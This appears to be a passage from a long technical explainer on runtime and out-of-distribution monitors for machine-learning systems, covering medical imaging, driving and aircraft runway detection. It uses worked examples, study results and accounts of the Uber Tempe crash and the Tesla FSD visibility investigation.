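The first wave of COVID-19 in 2020 brought previously uncommon lung patterns, while fewer patients came in with other diseases. The combined monitor detected the start and end of the wave, both with a delay. The classifier's AUROC, averaged over the findings, stayed roughly level throughout.

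That doesn't prove the classifier was safe to use during the wave. COVID-19 wasn't one of the 14 findings, so AUROC didn't measure whether the classifier recognised it. Software had also extracted the reference labels from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues point out that drift can make such labels less reliable. Averages can also hide changes. When the researchers artificially increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the average measures changed by less than 3%, but the F1 scores for individual findings were more sensitive.

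The monitors also worked better for some groups than for others. With 4,000 images in each batch, the combined monitor detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. For male patients, the increase had to reach 40%, and with 500 images the p-value never fell below 0.1, even at the largest increase tested. A small hospital might need months to take 4,000 chest X-rays, and its classifier could be wrong for many patients in that time.

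Monitoring inputs can be useful even when a hospital labels some of its images. Suppose the hospital checks 90 men and 10 women each month, and the classifier is wrong about 8% of men and 20% of women. The expected error rate in the sample is 9.2%. If 90% of patients are now women, the error rate across all patients is 18.8%, but the expected rate in the sample is still 9.2%. Kore and colleagues use a similar example to argue that an alarm can prompt a hospital to change how it samples.

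Alarms sometimes coincide with errors. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a network that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. Its monitor raised alarms when the images suddenly came from another manufacturer's machines or another age group, and the network's AUROC was lower on these images.

### A change that the classifier ignores

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things that an alarm might indicate: a change in the images, a change in the classifier's outputs, or worse performance. The study used two public chest X-ray classifiers and altered the test images in 30 ways, applying ten kinds of change (such as brightness, blur, noise and rotation) at three strengths each.

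One monitor used the classifier's internal representation (1,024 features from the next-to-last layer), reduced to the 64 directions in which the reference features varied most. The other used the classifier's logits for five findings. Both calculated an approximate maximum mean discrepancy between 200 reference images and 200 altered ones. The representation monitor raised an alarm in 97% of the 60 combinations of classifier and image change, and the logit monitor in 52%. On unaltered images, each raised an alarm in 3% to 7% of tests, so false positives don't explain the difference.

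To test whether an alarm can occur without any effect on the classifier, Badea and colleagues changed the features directly. The last layer calculates the logits $z$ from the features $h$ by

$$z = Wh + b,$$

where $W$ is a matrix of weights and $b$ a list of constants. Adding a vector $u$ to the features changes the logits by $Wu$, so the logits stay the same whenever $Wu = 0$. The vectors with this property form the *null space* of $W$. To find one, take any direction $v$ and subtract the part that affects the logits:

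$$v_{\text{null}} = v - W^{\top}(WW^{\top})^{-1}Wv.$$

Multiplying by $W$ confirms that nothing is left:

$$Wv_{\text{null}} = Wv - WW^{\top}(WW^{\top})^{-1}Wv = Wv - Wv = 0.$$

For example, suppose a classifier has two features and a single logit, $z = h_1 + 2h_2$. Starting from $v = (1, 0)$, the formula gives $v_{\text{null}} = (0.8, -0.4)$. The features (3, 1) give a logit of 5. Adding 2.5 times $v_{\text{null}}$ moves them to (5, 0), which also gives 5. A monitor that uses the features can detect this move, although the move can't change the classifier's output.

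Real classifiers allow many such changes. The weight matrix in the study had 18 rows, one per output, but only 11 of them had any numerical effect. This leaves 1,024 − 11 = 1,013 independent directions that change none of the outputs. It also means that the formula needs a generalised inverse.

Badea and colleagues added null-space changes of three sizes to each classifier's features. The representation monitor raised an alarm in all six cases, and the logit monitor never did. No output moved by more than about $4 \times 10^{-14}$, which is rounding error. The monitored features changed by amounts within the range that the altered images produced, so the alarms didn't depend on an unusually large change.

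These were changes to features, and it may be impossible to produce exactly the same changes by altering an image. But altering an image also moves features mostly in directions that don't affect the last layer's output. For the median image change, about 87% of the squared movement was in the null space for the five logits. The other 13% was still much more than the 0.5% we would expect from movement in a random direction, so the altered images did affect the outputs.

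A representation monitor can also miss a change that matters. Badea and colleagues repeated the experiment with two newer networks and moved the features as little as possible to add the same amount to all five logits. The logit monitor detected the two larger shifts in both networks, and these shifts made the classifiers' probabilities less accurate. The representation monitor raised no alarm for any of the shifts.

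### Which signal predicts harm

The study also tested whether the size of a monitor's signal predicts how much performance falls. For each signal, Badea and colleagues fitted a line to one classifier's results on nine of the ten kinds of image change. They then used the line to predict the other classifier's fall in performance on the tenth kind. The table shows the average prediction error divided by that of a baseline that always predicts the average fall in the cases used to fit the line. Values below 1 are better than the baseline.

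| Signal | Brier score | AUROC | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in average probabilities | 0.46 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| Change in average logits | 0.71 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| Change in average representation | 1.04 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| MMD of representation | 1.11 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

The change in average probabilities was the best predictor of a worse Brier score. For AUROC and F1, it was a worse predictor than the baseline, and the representation signals were the best. This is partly because the measures respond to different changes. If a fault adds 0.1 to every probability, the Brier score changes but AUROC doesn't, because the ranking of the images stays the same.

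The study planned only the Brier comparison in advance as its main test. In that comparison, three signals, all from the classifier's outputs, clearly beat both baselines after correction for multiple testing. The signal based on average probabilities has a built-in advantage because the Brier score uses the same probabilities. The AUROC and F1 results are exploratory, but they suggest that a hospital has to decide which kind of harm it cares about before it picks a signal.

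The two main classifiers were weak. Their average AUROCs were 0.733 and 0.714, below the 0.75 minimum in the study's protocol. The protocol had no rule for what to do if both failed, so Badea and colleagues kept the classifiers and narrowed the study's claims. The two newer networks reached 0.765 and 0.772. They gave the same null-space result, and average probabilities again predicted the Brier score best. The null-space result follows from the algebra, so it doesn't depend on accuracy, but the ranking of signals might well be different with stronger classifiers.

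The image changes were also synthetic. In chest X-ray tests, Stammel and colleagues compared the performance changes caused by simple alterations with those on real shifted images. The correlation was 0.30 for the best alteration, a change in sharpness, and 0.93 for images from a generative model. The 97% and 52% alarm rates were measured on one set of synthetic changes, so they may not hold in a working hospital.

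### Estimating performance without labels

A hospital wants an error rate from a monitor. In *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025) argue that drift detection doesn't adequately measure how a shift affects performance, and they propose a method for tabular data that estimates performance directly. Similar methods exist for images.

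Most of these methods start from the classifier's confidence. A classifier is *calibrated* if, for example, it is right about 80% of the images to which it gives 80% confidence. Its accuracy on $n$ new images should then be close to its average confidence $s_i$:

$$\widehat{\text{accuracy}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i.$$

If the classifier is overconfident, the developer can correct for this with labelled validation images. Suppose its accuracy on those images was 85% and its average confidence was 90%. If its average confidence falls by 6 points to 84% on new images, the *difference of confidences* method subtracts 6 points from 85% and estimates an accuracy of 79%. A second method, *average thresholded confidence*, finds the level that the classifier's confidence exceeds on 85% of the validation images. The estimated accuracy is the share of new images on which its confidence exceeds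 that level.

*Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) extends these methods to estimate the numbers of true and false positives and negatives. It applies the corrections separately to images the classifier labels positive and those it labels negative. On three chest X-ray collections, the estimates were reliable under real differences between collections, but simulated changes in image appearance and disease prevalence exposed important failures.

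An estimate based on a classifier's confidence can fail badly when disease prevalence changes. Suppose a calibrated classifier detects 80% of pneumonia cases and wrongly calls 10% of patients without it positive. In a hospital where 20% of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, it makes 160 correct positive calls and 80 wrong ones, so 67% of its positive calls are right. Suppose its average confidence is 71% for the correct positive calls and 58% for the wrong ones, so its average across all positive calls is also 67%.

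The classifier then moves to a clinic where 2% of patients have pneumonia. It now makes 16 correct positive calls and 98 wrong ones, so only 14% are right. If the images within each group look the same as before, the average confidence of the positive calls falls only to 60%, so the estimated share of correct calls is far above the actual 14%.

Roschewitz (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, notes that softmax confidence is also a poor measure of errors that arise because a model has never seen a kind of input. If a concept shift leaves the images unchanged, confidence doesn't change either, so a performance estimate based on confidence can't reflect the extra errors.

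Corrections can greatly reduce the error in a performance estimate and still leave it inaccurate. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares estimates of sensitivity and precision under shift. In one test on CIFAR-10, uncorrected softmax confidence was off by about 40 percentage points on average, and threshold confidence with a separate threshold for each class was off by 8.5. If a classifier detects a disease in 90% of patients who have it, its sensitivity could fall to 81.5%, almost doubling the missed cases, while an estimate with an 8.5-point error still showed 90%.

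Badea and colleagues also trained a model to predict the error on each image from the classifier's outputs. It explained only 6% and 8% of the variation in error for the two main classifiers. They describe the model as a weak version of a published method, so this result doesn't show how well a well-trained error predictor could do.

### Retinal screening in Thailand

Someone has to deal with each flagged image, and benchmarks don't measure that burden. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand and observed a system used there to screen retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy. According to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, the clinics were in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces, and the research built on a partnership with the Ministry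 of Public Health.

About 21% of the photographs were too poor for the system to grade. A quality check accepts some images and sends others to a fallback, which is also how a clinic would use an OOD score, although the two measure different things. An earlier accuracy study in the same national programme, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), used 25,326 images, all of them gradable. That study could show a clinic how well the system graded usable photographs, but not how many of its patients would get no grade.

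The harm from rejecting a photograph depends on whether the patient reaches the fallback. Suppose 1,000 patients have one photograph each, 100 of them have disease that needs treatment, and the check rejects 21% of photographs regardless of disease. It rejects 210 patients, 21 with disease and 189 without. If the clinic refers all 210 to a specialist and 30% don't go, about six patients with disease go unexamined. If the classifier detects 91% of disease in accepted photographs, it misses about seven of the other 79 patients with disease. Rejections would then lead to nearly as many missed patients as the classifier's own errors, but the classifier's measured accuracy would not include the patients missed through rejection.

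*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later prospective study in Thailand, reports on 7,651 patients. For vision-threatening retinopathy, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%, compared with 84.8% and 95.5% for retina specialists who also read the images. The programme referred 31.5% of patients, but this figure combines retinal disease, ungradable images and poor eyesight, so it doesn't show how many referrals were due to image quality. A commentary, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, says the study left open important questions about the benefits to care, including whether an immediate result makes patients more likely to attend a referral.

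### Linking a flag to a patient's outcome

Kore et al., Zamzmi et al. and Badea et al. all measured alarms or flags, and two of the three groups also measured classifier performance. None followed patients from an OOD flag to an outcome. A prospective study could randomly assign patients to two groups. In one, a specialist would promptly read every flagged image. In the other, the software would record the flag, but the hospital would handle the image as usual. The researchers would then compare missed diagnoses, delays and unnecessary procedures.

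Evaluating a detector in use also requires confirmed diagnoses for a random sample of accepted images. If only flagged patients get a second reading, errors on accepted images go unnoticed and the detector looks better than it is. Badea and colleagues recommend that the next study of monitors collect diagnoses prospectively, use stronger classifiers and include data from a later period or another institution.

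Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose prompt review halves the rate of serious missed diagnoses, from 2 to 1 per 1,000 patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 23,500 patients in each group. A hospital that takes 100 eligible images a day, each from a different patient, would need about 15 months to enrol both groups.

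## Driving and flight: monitor tests and accident records

A hospital can queue a flagged X-ray until a specialist has time to read it. But a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 14 metres every second, so when its monitor flags a camera frame, something else has to take control almost immediately. The car also plans its path around the boxes drawn by an *object detector*, such as the pedestrian detector described earlier.

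### Missed objects, crowded frames and short deadlines

If the detector draws no box around a person, that person gets no score, as in the earlier example of the missed child. Unfamiliar objects can be missed in the same way. Taha, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) note in *Detecting What Matters* that ordinary detectors either ignore objects from unknown classes or confidently assign them to a known class. For example, a detector might label a heavy piece of metal in the lane as litter, and the car might drive into it.

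A score for the whole frame has to cover many objects at once. Suppose a detector misses 5% of pedestrians, independently of each other. With ten pedestrians in the frame, the chance of at least one miss is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40,$$

so even a perfect monitor of misses would flag four in ten such frames. Many of the missed people would be far away or walking along the opposite pavement. Researchers therefore often count only the objects that matter to the car. Taha and colleagues, for instance, call an object harmful if it lies in a zone ahead of the car. The zone's length is a fixed minimum plus the distance the car travels in two seconds.

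False alarms also add up quickly. A camera that takes 10 frames a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of them raises 360 false alarms an hour. The car could wait for three flagged frames in a row before responding, but neighbouring frames look alike, so a monitor that wrongly flags one is likely to flag the next two as well. Waiting for the third frame also delays the response by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 3 metres.

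The fallback also takes time. A car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 2.3 seconds and 16 metres to stop from 50 km/h, and 5.1 seconds and 78 metres from 110 km/h. Hard braking for a false alarm can cause a rear-end collision, and a car stopped in a motorway lane is also a hazard. Handing control to a driver is gentler, but the driver may be looking elsewhere. A test of a vehicle monitor should therefore measure how early the monitor raises flags as well as how many errors it catches.

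### Predicting missed people in photographs

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a monitor to predict whether an object detector had missed anyone in an image. The monitor compares the internal features of the detector, YOLOv8, with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network trained on unlabelled images. It turns each set of features into a list of 64 numbers and calculates the cosine similarity between the two lists. During training, the monitor learned to give high similarity when YOLOv8 had found everyone in an image and low similarity when YOLOv8 had missed someone. An ordinary OOD score doesn't learn from examples of failure.

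The main test used 2,693 everyday photographs from COCO, a public image collection, with 10,777 labelled people. The positive class was images in which the detector missed at least one person, and the researchers set the threshold to flag 5% of the images in which it found everyone. They then measured *person recall*, the share of labelled people that the detector found, in the accepted (unflagged) images only.

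Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people. In the images a monitor accepted, it found between 65.1% and 65.5% with each of three OOD scores as the monitor, and 84.5% with the new monitor. The OOD scores had AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.54 for telling images with a missed person from the others, while the new monitor reached 0.93. The detector missed more than a third of the people in COCO's test photographs, but these photographs resemble its training images, so an OOD score had little to detect.

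Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor had an advantage over the OOD scores because it learned from labelled failures. A classifier trained on the same labels but using only DINO's features reached 69.1% recall. When they kept both networks' features and replaced the cosine similarity with an ordinary classification layer, recall was 83.7%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from combining failure labels with the detector's own features.

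Recall among accepted images can rise simply because a monitor rejects difficult scenes. Suppose a car records 80 frames with one pedestrian each and 20 frames with ten each. Its detector finds 95% of the pedestrians in the first group and 60% in the second, so overall recall is 70%. A monitor that flags all 20 crowded frames raises recall to 95% among the accepted ones, but the detector finds no more pedestrians than before, and the car has to use its fallback on every busy street.

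The new monitor helped much less when Zimmermann and colleagues kept the same threshold and tested it on six other kinds of image. The table gives person recall among accepted images. GRAM compares correlations between features with the range seen in training. The nearest-neighbour and ViM scores work much as they do for classifiers.

| Images | No monitor | GRAM | Nearest neighbour | ViM | New monitor |
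|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 64.3% | 65.4% | 65.1% | 65.5% | 84.5% |
| Rain, snow or fog | 66.1% | 67.8% | 68.3% | 67.3% | 71.4% |
| Cartoons | 13.2% | 13.2% | 14.3% | 14.9% | 19.3% |
| Sketches | 24.9% | 26.0% | 32.7% | 34.1% | 29.5% |
| Paintings | 29.7% | 31.0% | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.2% |
| Handmade objects | 31.5% | 31.5% | 38.5% | 34.5% | 37.0% |
| Tattoos | 9.5% | 9.5% | 10.1% | 11.2% | 11.9% |
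| Average of the six shifts | 29.1% | 29.8% | 32.8% | 32.4% | 34.2% |

On average, the new monitor raised recall by about 5 percentage points under these shifts, compared with 20 points on ordinary photographs. ViM did better than the monitor on sketches, and the nearest-neighbour score did better on both sketches and handmade objects. The paper concludes that recall is also 85% on new kinds of image, but it was 34.2% in the paper's own results.

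The threshold may be part of the problem. The new monitor still had an average AUROC of 0.80 under the shifts, so it ranked images fairly well. A stricter threshold would probably have raised recall among accepted images, but the monitor would have accepted fewer images. A developer can't choose that threshold without labelled examples of the new conditions.

In rain, snow and fog, the most relevant shifts for driving, the monitor reduced the share of people missed in accepted images from 33.9% to 28.6%. The system must also run DINO alongside the detector, and Zimmermann and colleagues leave measuring the delay to future work. They suggest checking only some video frames to save time, which would make some warnings arrive later.

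### Missed objects in lidar scans

Many autonomous vehicles also use lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) developed a monitor for CenterPoint, a lidar detector. A parked van may gradually hide a cyclist, so they expected several consecutive scans to reveal more than a single scan.

TRIM works on a fixed, already trained detector. For each channel of features in selected layers, it calculates the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. A second network uses these statistics from four scans, spanning 1.5 seconds, to estimate the probability that the detector has missed something in the latest scan.

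The tests used nuScenes, a public collection of 20-second driving scenes. They covered only road users in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car. A scan counted as an error if at least one of these road users had no predicted box of the right class within 3 metres. By this definition, 918 of the 6,019 test scans (15%) were errors.

In the table, error scans are the positive class. The last column gives the share of error-free scans that each monitor flags when it catches 95% of the error scans.

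| Monitor | AUROC | False alarms at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's highest confidence in the scan | 0.436 | 95.7% |
| Distance to the 50 nearest error-free training scans | 0.617 | 87.4% |
| TRIM with one scan | 0.686 | 81.8% |
| TRIM with four scans | 0.704 | 75.9% |

The confidence score did worse than chance. Yatbaz and colleagues think this is because scans with a missed object usually contain more objects, so at least one is more likely to get a high score. The score can therefore be highest in crowded scenes, where the detector is most likely to miss an object.

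At 95% recall, TRIM with four scans would catch about 872 of the 918 error scans and wrongly flag about 3,870 of the other 5,101. Of the accepted scans, 3.6% would then contain a miss, compared with 15% without a monitor. But the car would be in fallback for 79% of scans. At 50% recall, the false alarm rate drops to 23.9%, but half of the error scans go unflagged. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore present TRIM as an additional signal that takes little compute, not as a safety mechanism on its own.

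They also tested whether a slightly weaker version could predict errors in future scans. Its AUROC was 0.692 for the current scan, 0.697 for the scan half a second later, and 0.668 for the scan 2.5 seconds later. These results don't show how much warning the monitor gives, because if the detector is already missing a cyclist and will still be missing the cyclist half a second later, the monitor can predict the later error by recognising the present one. Measuring warning time would require testing how long before the first miss the monitor raises an alarm.

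### Runways

A pilot on approach has longer to react at first. An airliner flying at 140 knots, a typical approach speed, is 77 seconds from the runway when it is 3 nautical miles away. A pilot who loses confidence in a vision system at that point can switch to other instruments or abandon the landing. At 0.08 nautical miles, the pilot has only 2 seconds to respond.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three kinds of monitor on a network that locates runways in images between these two distances:

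- The *operating-domain monitor* checks the aircraft's position and angle against the limits of a normal approach. It doesn't use the image.
- The *OOD monitor* checks whether the image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy and number of edges lie within the usual range of the training images.
- The *model-scope monitor* checks whether the network's outputs for a detected runway resemble its outputs for correct detections in training.

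Dario and colleagues reserve the term "OOD monitor" for methods that examine only the input. By their definition, softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores are model-scope monitors, because they use the network's features or outputs.

The first test used 2,212 synthetic images, and the network was wrong on 20.2% of them. The middle three columns of the table are percentages of all images, and the last column is calculated from them.

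| Monitor | Errors flagged | Accepted errors | Correct images flagged | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Operating domain and model scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

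The three monitors together removed about half of the errors, as Dario and colleagues emphasise, but they also flagged 40.8% of all images. Flagging that many images at random would have reduced accepted errors to 12.0% of all images, not much worse than the 10.5% in the table. The error rate among accepted images fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%, and adding the OOD monitor to the other two didn't lower it.

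Whether this is an improvement depends on the fallback. If the pilot can always land safely without the vision system, flagging more images leads to fewer dangerous outputs. But the network is wrong on more than one in six accepted images, so the lack of a flag gives the pilot little reason to trust its output. The operating-domain monitor's false alarms are also different in kind, because the network was never intended to work outside those limits, even if it often does.

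In a second test, Dario and colleagues corrupted the images. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the operating-domain monitor couldn't detect the change. Here are some of the results, again as percentages of all images.

| Corruption | Network wrong | Accepted errors, OOD monitor | Correct images flagged, OOD monitor | Accepted errors, model-scope monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24.2% | 15.3% | 31.1% | 19.2% |
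| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 21.3% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 32.6% |
| Light noise | 31.9% | 0.0% | 67.9% | 28.0% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 76.9% |

The OOD monitor caught every error under noise because it flagged almost every noisy image. With light noise, the network's output was correct for about two-thirds of the flagged images. With medium frosted blur, the network's error rate nearly doubled, but the monitor flagged 19.4% of images, almost the same as the 19.1% it flagged in the uncorrupted set. Frosted blur apparently changes the four measured properties too little to put most images outside the usual range.

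The model-scope monitor missed most of the errors under heavy noise. One likely reason is that it examines the outputs for each detected runway, so it has nothing to examine when noise prevents the network from finding one. Dario and colleagues conclude that all three kinds of monitor still reject too many usable images for safety-critical systems.

A second landing study reports a much higher AUROC for a different task. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) studied a network that locates the four corners of a runway. They broke its internal features down into 512 recurring patterns. They labelled a pattern "content" (a runway edge, for example) if it was about equally common in images from four sources, including a flight simulator and satellite maps. They labelled the rest "style" (the colours of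 one simulator, for example).

The monitor checks which patterns are active in an image, and needed only 34 of them to reach an AUROC of 0.96. The test compared images that contained the runway with images cropped so that all four corners were out of view. The AUROC therefore measures how well the monitor recognises that there is no complete runway to measure, not whether it can detect a badly placed corner when the runway is in view.

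Valentin and colleagues say that misplacing the runway's corners by more than two pixels can put the aircraft's estimated position wrong by hundreds of metres. The network's median error was 1.9 pixels, so about half of the test images had errors larger than that. All of these images contained a runway, so a monitor that mainly checks for one would probably accept most of them.

The division into content and style has limits too. If all four sources show mostly clear skies, a pattern that depends on clear skies will count as content. Relying on content also doesn't guarantee accuracy. A network trained from scratch relied on content patterns about as much as the pre-trained one (80% against 82%), but its median error was 3.2 pixels.

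### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the system's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system kept changing how it classified her.

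| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | Unknown object | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between none and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | None, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path |

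The system used an object's label to predict its movement. Each time the label changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions for that prediction, so it never detected that she was steadily crossing the road. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

The car was travelling at about 45 mph, or 20 metres per second. To stop in time at a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, it would have needed to start braking about 1.7 seconds before impact. The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had built in a one-second delay before any emergency response because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

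The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. The NTSB doesn't decide legal liability.

The car is not known to have used an OOD score, so the crash isn't evidence that one failed. The sensors did detect the woman, so this also wasn't the kind of missed object that Zimmermann and Yatbaz and their colleagues tried to predict. A consistency monitor, which Dario and colleagues include among model-scope monitors, might have flagged the changing labels more than two seconds before the impact. To judge whether that would have been practical, we would need to know how often labels changed in the same way on uneventful drives. The operator was looking at her phone, so the flag would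 also have needed another fallback.

### Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a camera-based driver-assistance system that the driver has to supervise. Its *degradation detection* is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras' view and warn the driver. This makes it a kind of runtime monitor, with the driver as the fallback.

NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 to assess how well Tesla's FSD detects and responds to poor visibility. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* describes four initial crash reports. In one crash, a Tesla with FSD engaged killed a pedestrian, and another involved an alleged injury.

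On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) estimates that the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002 in the preliminary evaluation. An upgrade means the agency has enough information to suggest a safety problem may be real and significant, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. The agency must also conduct an engineering analysis before it can pursue a recall, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*.

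Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the agency's description of the crashes. In those the agency had reviewed, the system either didn't detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or didn't warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, where the system again either didn't detect the problem or warned the driver too late. In each of these, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

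The agency made these observations about individual crashes and has not concluded that the vehicles have a safety defect. NHTSA's later letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, still refers to FSD's "potential failure" to detect poor visibility and alert the driver in time. Just Auto reports nine incidents that may be connected to the problem, including one fatal crash and two with injuries, and says the agency was examining six more. Tesla has updated the degradation detection since the fatal crash, but Jalopnik reports that the update would have affected only three of the nine incidents.

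We can't work out from nine crashes how often the system fails to give a warning. Suppose it failed 1,000 times and nine of those failures led to a crash. Its failure rate would be 0.1% if drivers had met dangerous glare or fog a million times, but 50% if they had met it 2,000 times. The crash records would be the same in both cases. The agency also believes that limitations in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting of crashes.

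The latest official step is the information request. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese account of a report by the news site Electrek, dates it to 2 July 2026 and says Tesla had until 12 August to answer its 24 questions. One is a request for material related to an internal Tesla document called "radar saves us". The document's title doesn't prove the allegation that Tesla knew removing radar was risky. Another question is about a 2024 change that turned a red degradation alert yellow and removed its sound. That change could affect how quickly a driver reacts even when detection works.

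In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the engineering analysis as still under way. It also reported that a Tesla hit a parked police car in Fairfield, California, on 13 October, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. If his account is accurate, a warning that relied on him to take over would have needed to wake him. Investigators haven't confirmed that FSD was active, and nobody has established that poor visibility played a part.

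It isn't publicly known whether Tesla's degradation detection uses an OOD score. Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. An OOD score might not be the right tool here anyway. Sun glare is common on ordinary roads, so a large set of driving images probably includes plenty of it, and a frame full of glare could get a low score because it resembles the training images. The driver still needs a warning when glare hides the road from the camera, even if the network has trained on similar frames.

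## How missed cases create unwarranted confidence

Suppose a classifier labels 10,000 medical images, of which 500 are OOD. It mislabels 4% of the in-distribution images and 30% of the OOD images, for a total of 380 + 150 = 530 errors. A detector flags 80% of the OOD images and 5% of the in-distribution images. Within each group, it flags correctly and incorrectly labeled images at the same rate.

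| | Images | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 875 | 139 | 15.9% |
| Accepted | 9,125 | 391 | 4.3% |
| All | 10,000 | 530 | 5.3% |

If the software displays the detector's decision beside each answer, 74% of the errors are marked "accepted". A flag is useful evidence because it triples the chance that the answer is wrong, but an accepted mark lowers that chance only from 5.3% to 4.3%.

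Of the 391 accepted errors, 361 are on in-distribution images. A detector that caught every OOD image and raised the same false alarms would still accept those 361. The other 30 are on OOD images the detector missed, and a radiologist would see one in about every 300 accepted images. Since 96% of accepted answers are right, the radiologist has little reason from daily experience to doubt the mark.

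### When the missed images are the confident mistakes

The example assumes that the detector is equally likely to miss an OOD image whether or not the classifier misreads it. That is optimistic for a detector that uses the softmax score, because a classifier can be most confident when it is wrong, as Gutbrod and colleagues found with unfamiliar surgical instruments.

Suppose the classifier misclassifies 80 of the 100 missed OOD images instead of 30. Accepted errors rise from 391 to 441, which is 83% of all errors. The detector still flags 80% of OOD images and 5% of the others, so its measured performance hasn't changed. A radiologist who also looks at the classifier's confidence will find it high for most of the accepted errors.

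Those two flagging rates are compatible with anywhere from 0 to 480 accepted errors. The count is 0 if the flagged images include all 530 errors. It is 480 if the classifier read every flagged in-distribution image correctly and misread every missed OOD image.

### How much checking a reader can lose

Suppose a radiologist reviews all 10,000 images along with the classifier's answers and, without a detector, corrects 60% of the classifier's errors, leaving 212. With the detector, the radiologist checks flagged images more carefully and corrects 80% of the errors there, but checks accepted images less carefully and corrects only 50%. In the original example, this leaves about 28 errors in flagged images and 196 in accepted ones, a total of 223 after rounding, which is slightly more than without the detector.

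Accepted errors outnumber flagged ones by 2.8 to 1, so a drop of one percentage point in the share of accepted errors the radiologist corrects cancels a gain of 2.8 points on flagged ones. Even if the radiologist corrected every flagged error, a drop of about 14 points on accepted ones would cancel the benefit.

In *StyleGAN2-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Imaging*, Woodland, Wood and colleagues (2023) trained a generative model on CT images of the liver to find scans on which a network that outlines the liver was likely to fail. They warn that if the network fails on an OOD scan and the detector doesn't flag it, a clinician may wrongly assume that the outline is correct.

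Their results suggest this could happen with ascites (fluid in the abdomen). The detector's best score had an AUROC of at least 0.91 for images of other body regions, but only 0.66 for livers with ascites. A clinician would probably notice a brain scan without help. Ascites is more worrying because an earlier liver network failed completely on images that showed it. However, the 0.66 is uncertain because the ascites images came from only three scans.

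Woodland and colleagues didn't test how clinicians respond to an unflagged failure. No published study seems to isolate how the absence of an OOD warning affects people reading the images. Such a study would show them the same wrong answers marked as accepted by a detector, left unmarked by a detector, and with no detector in use. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with other software that helps people interpret images.

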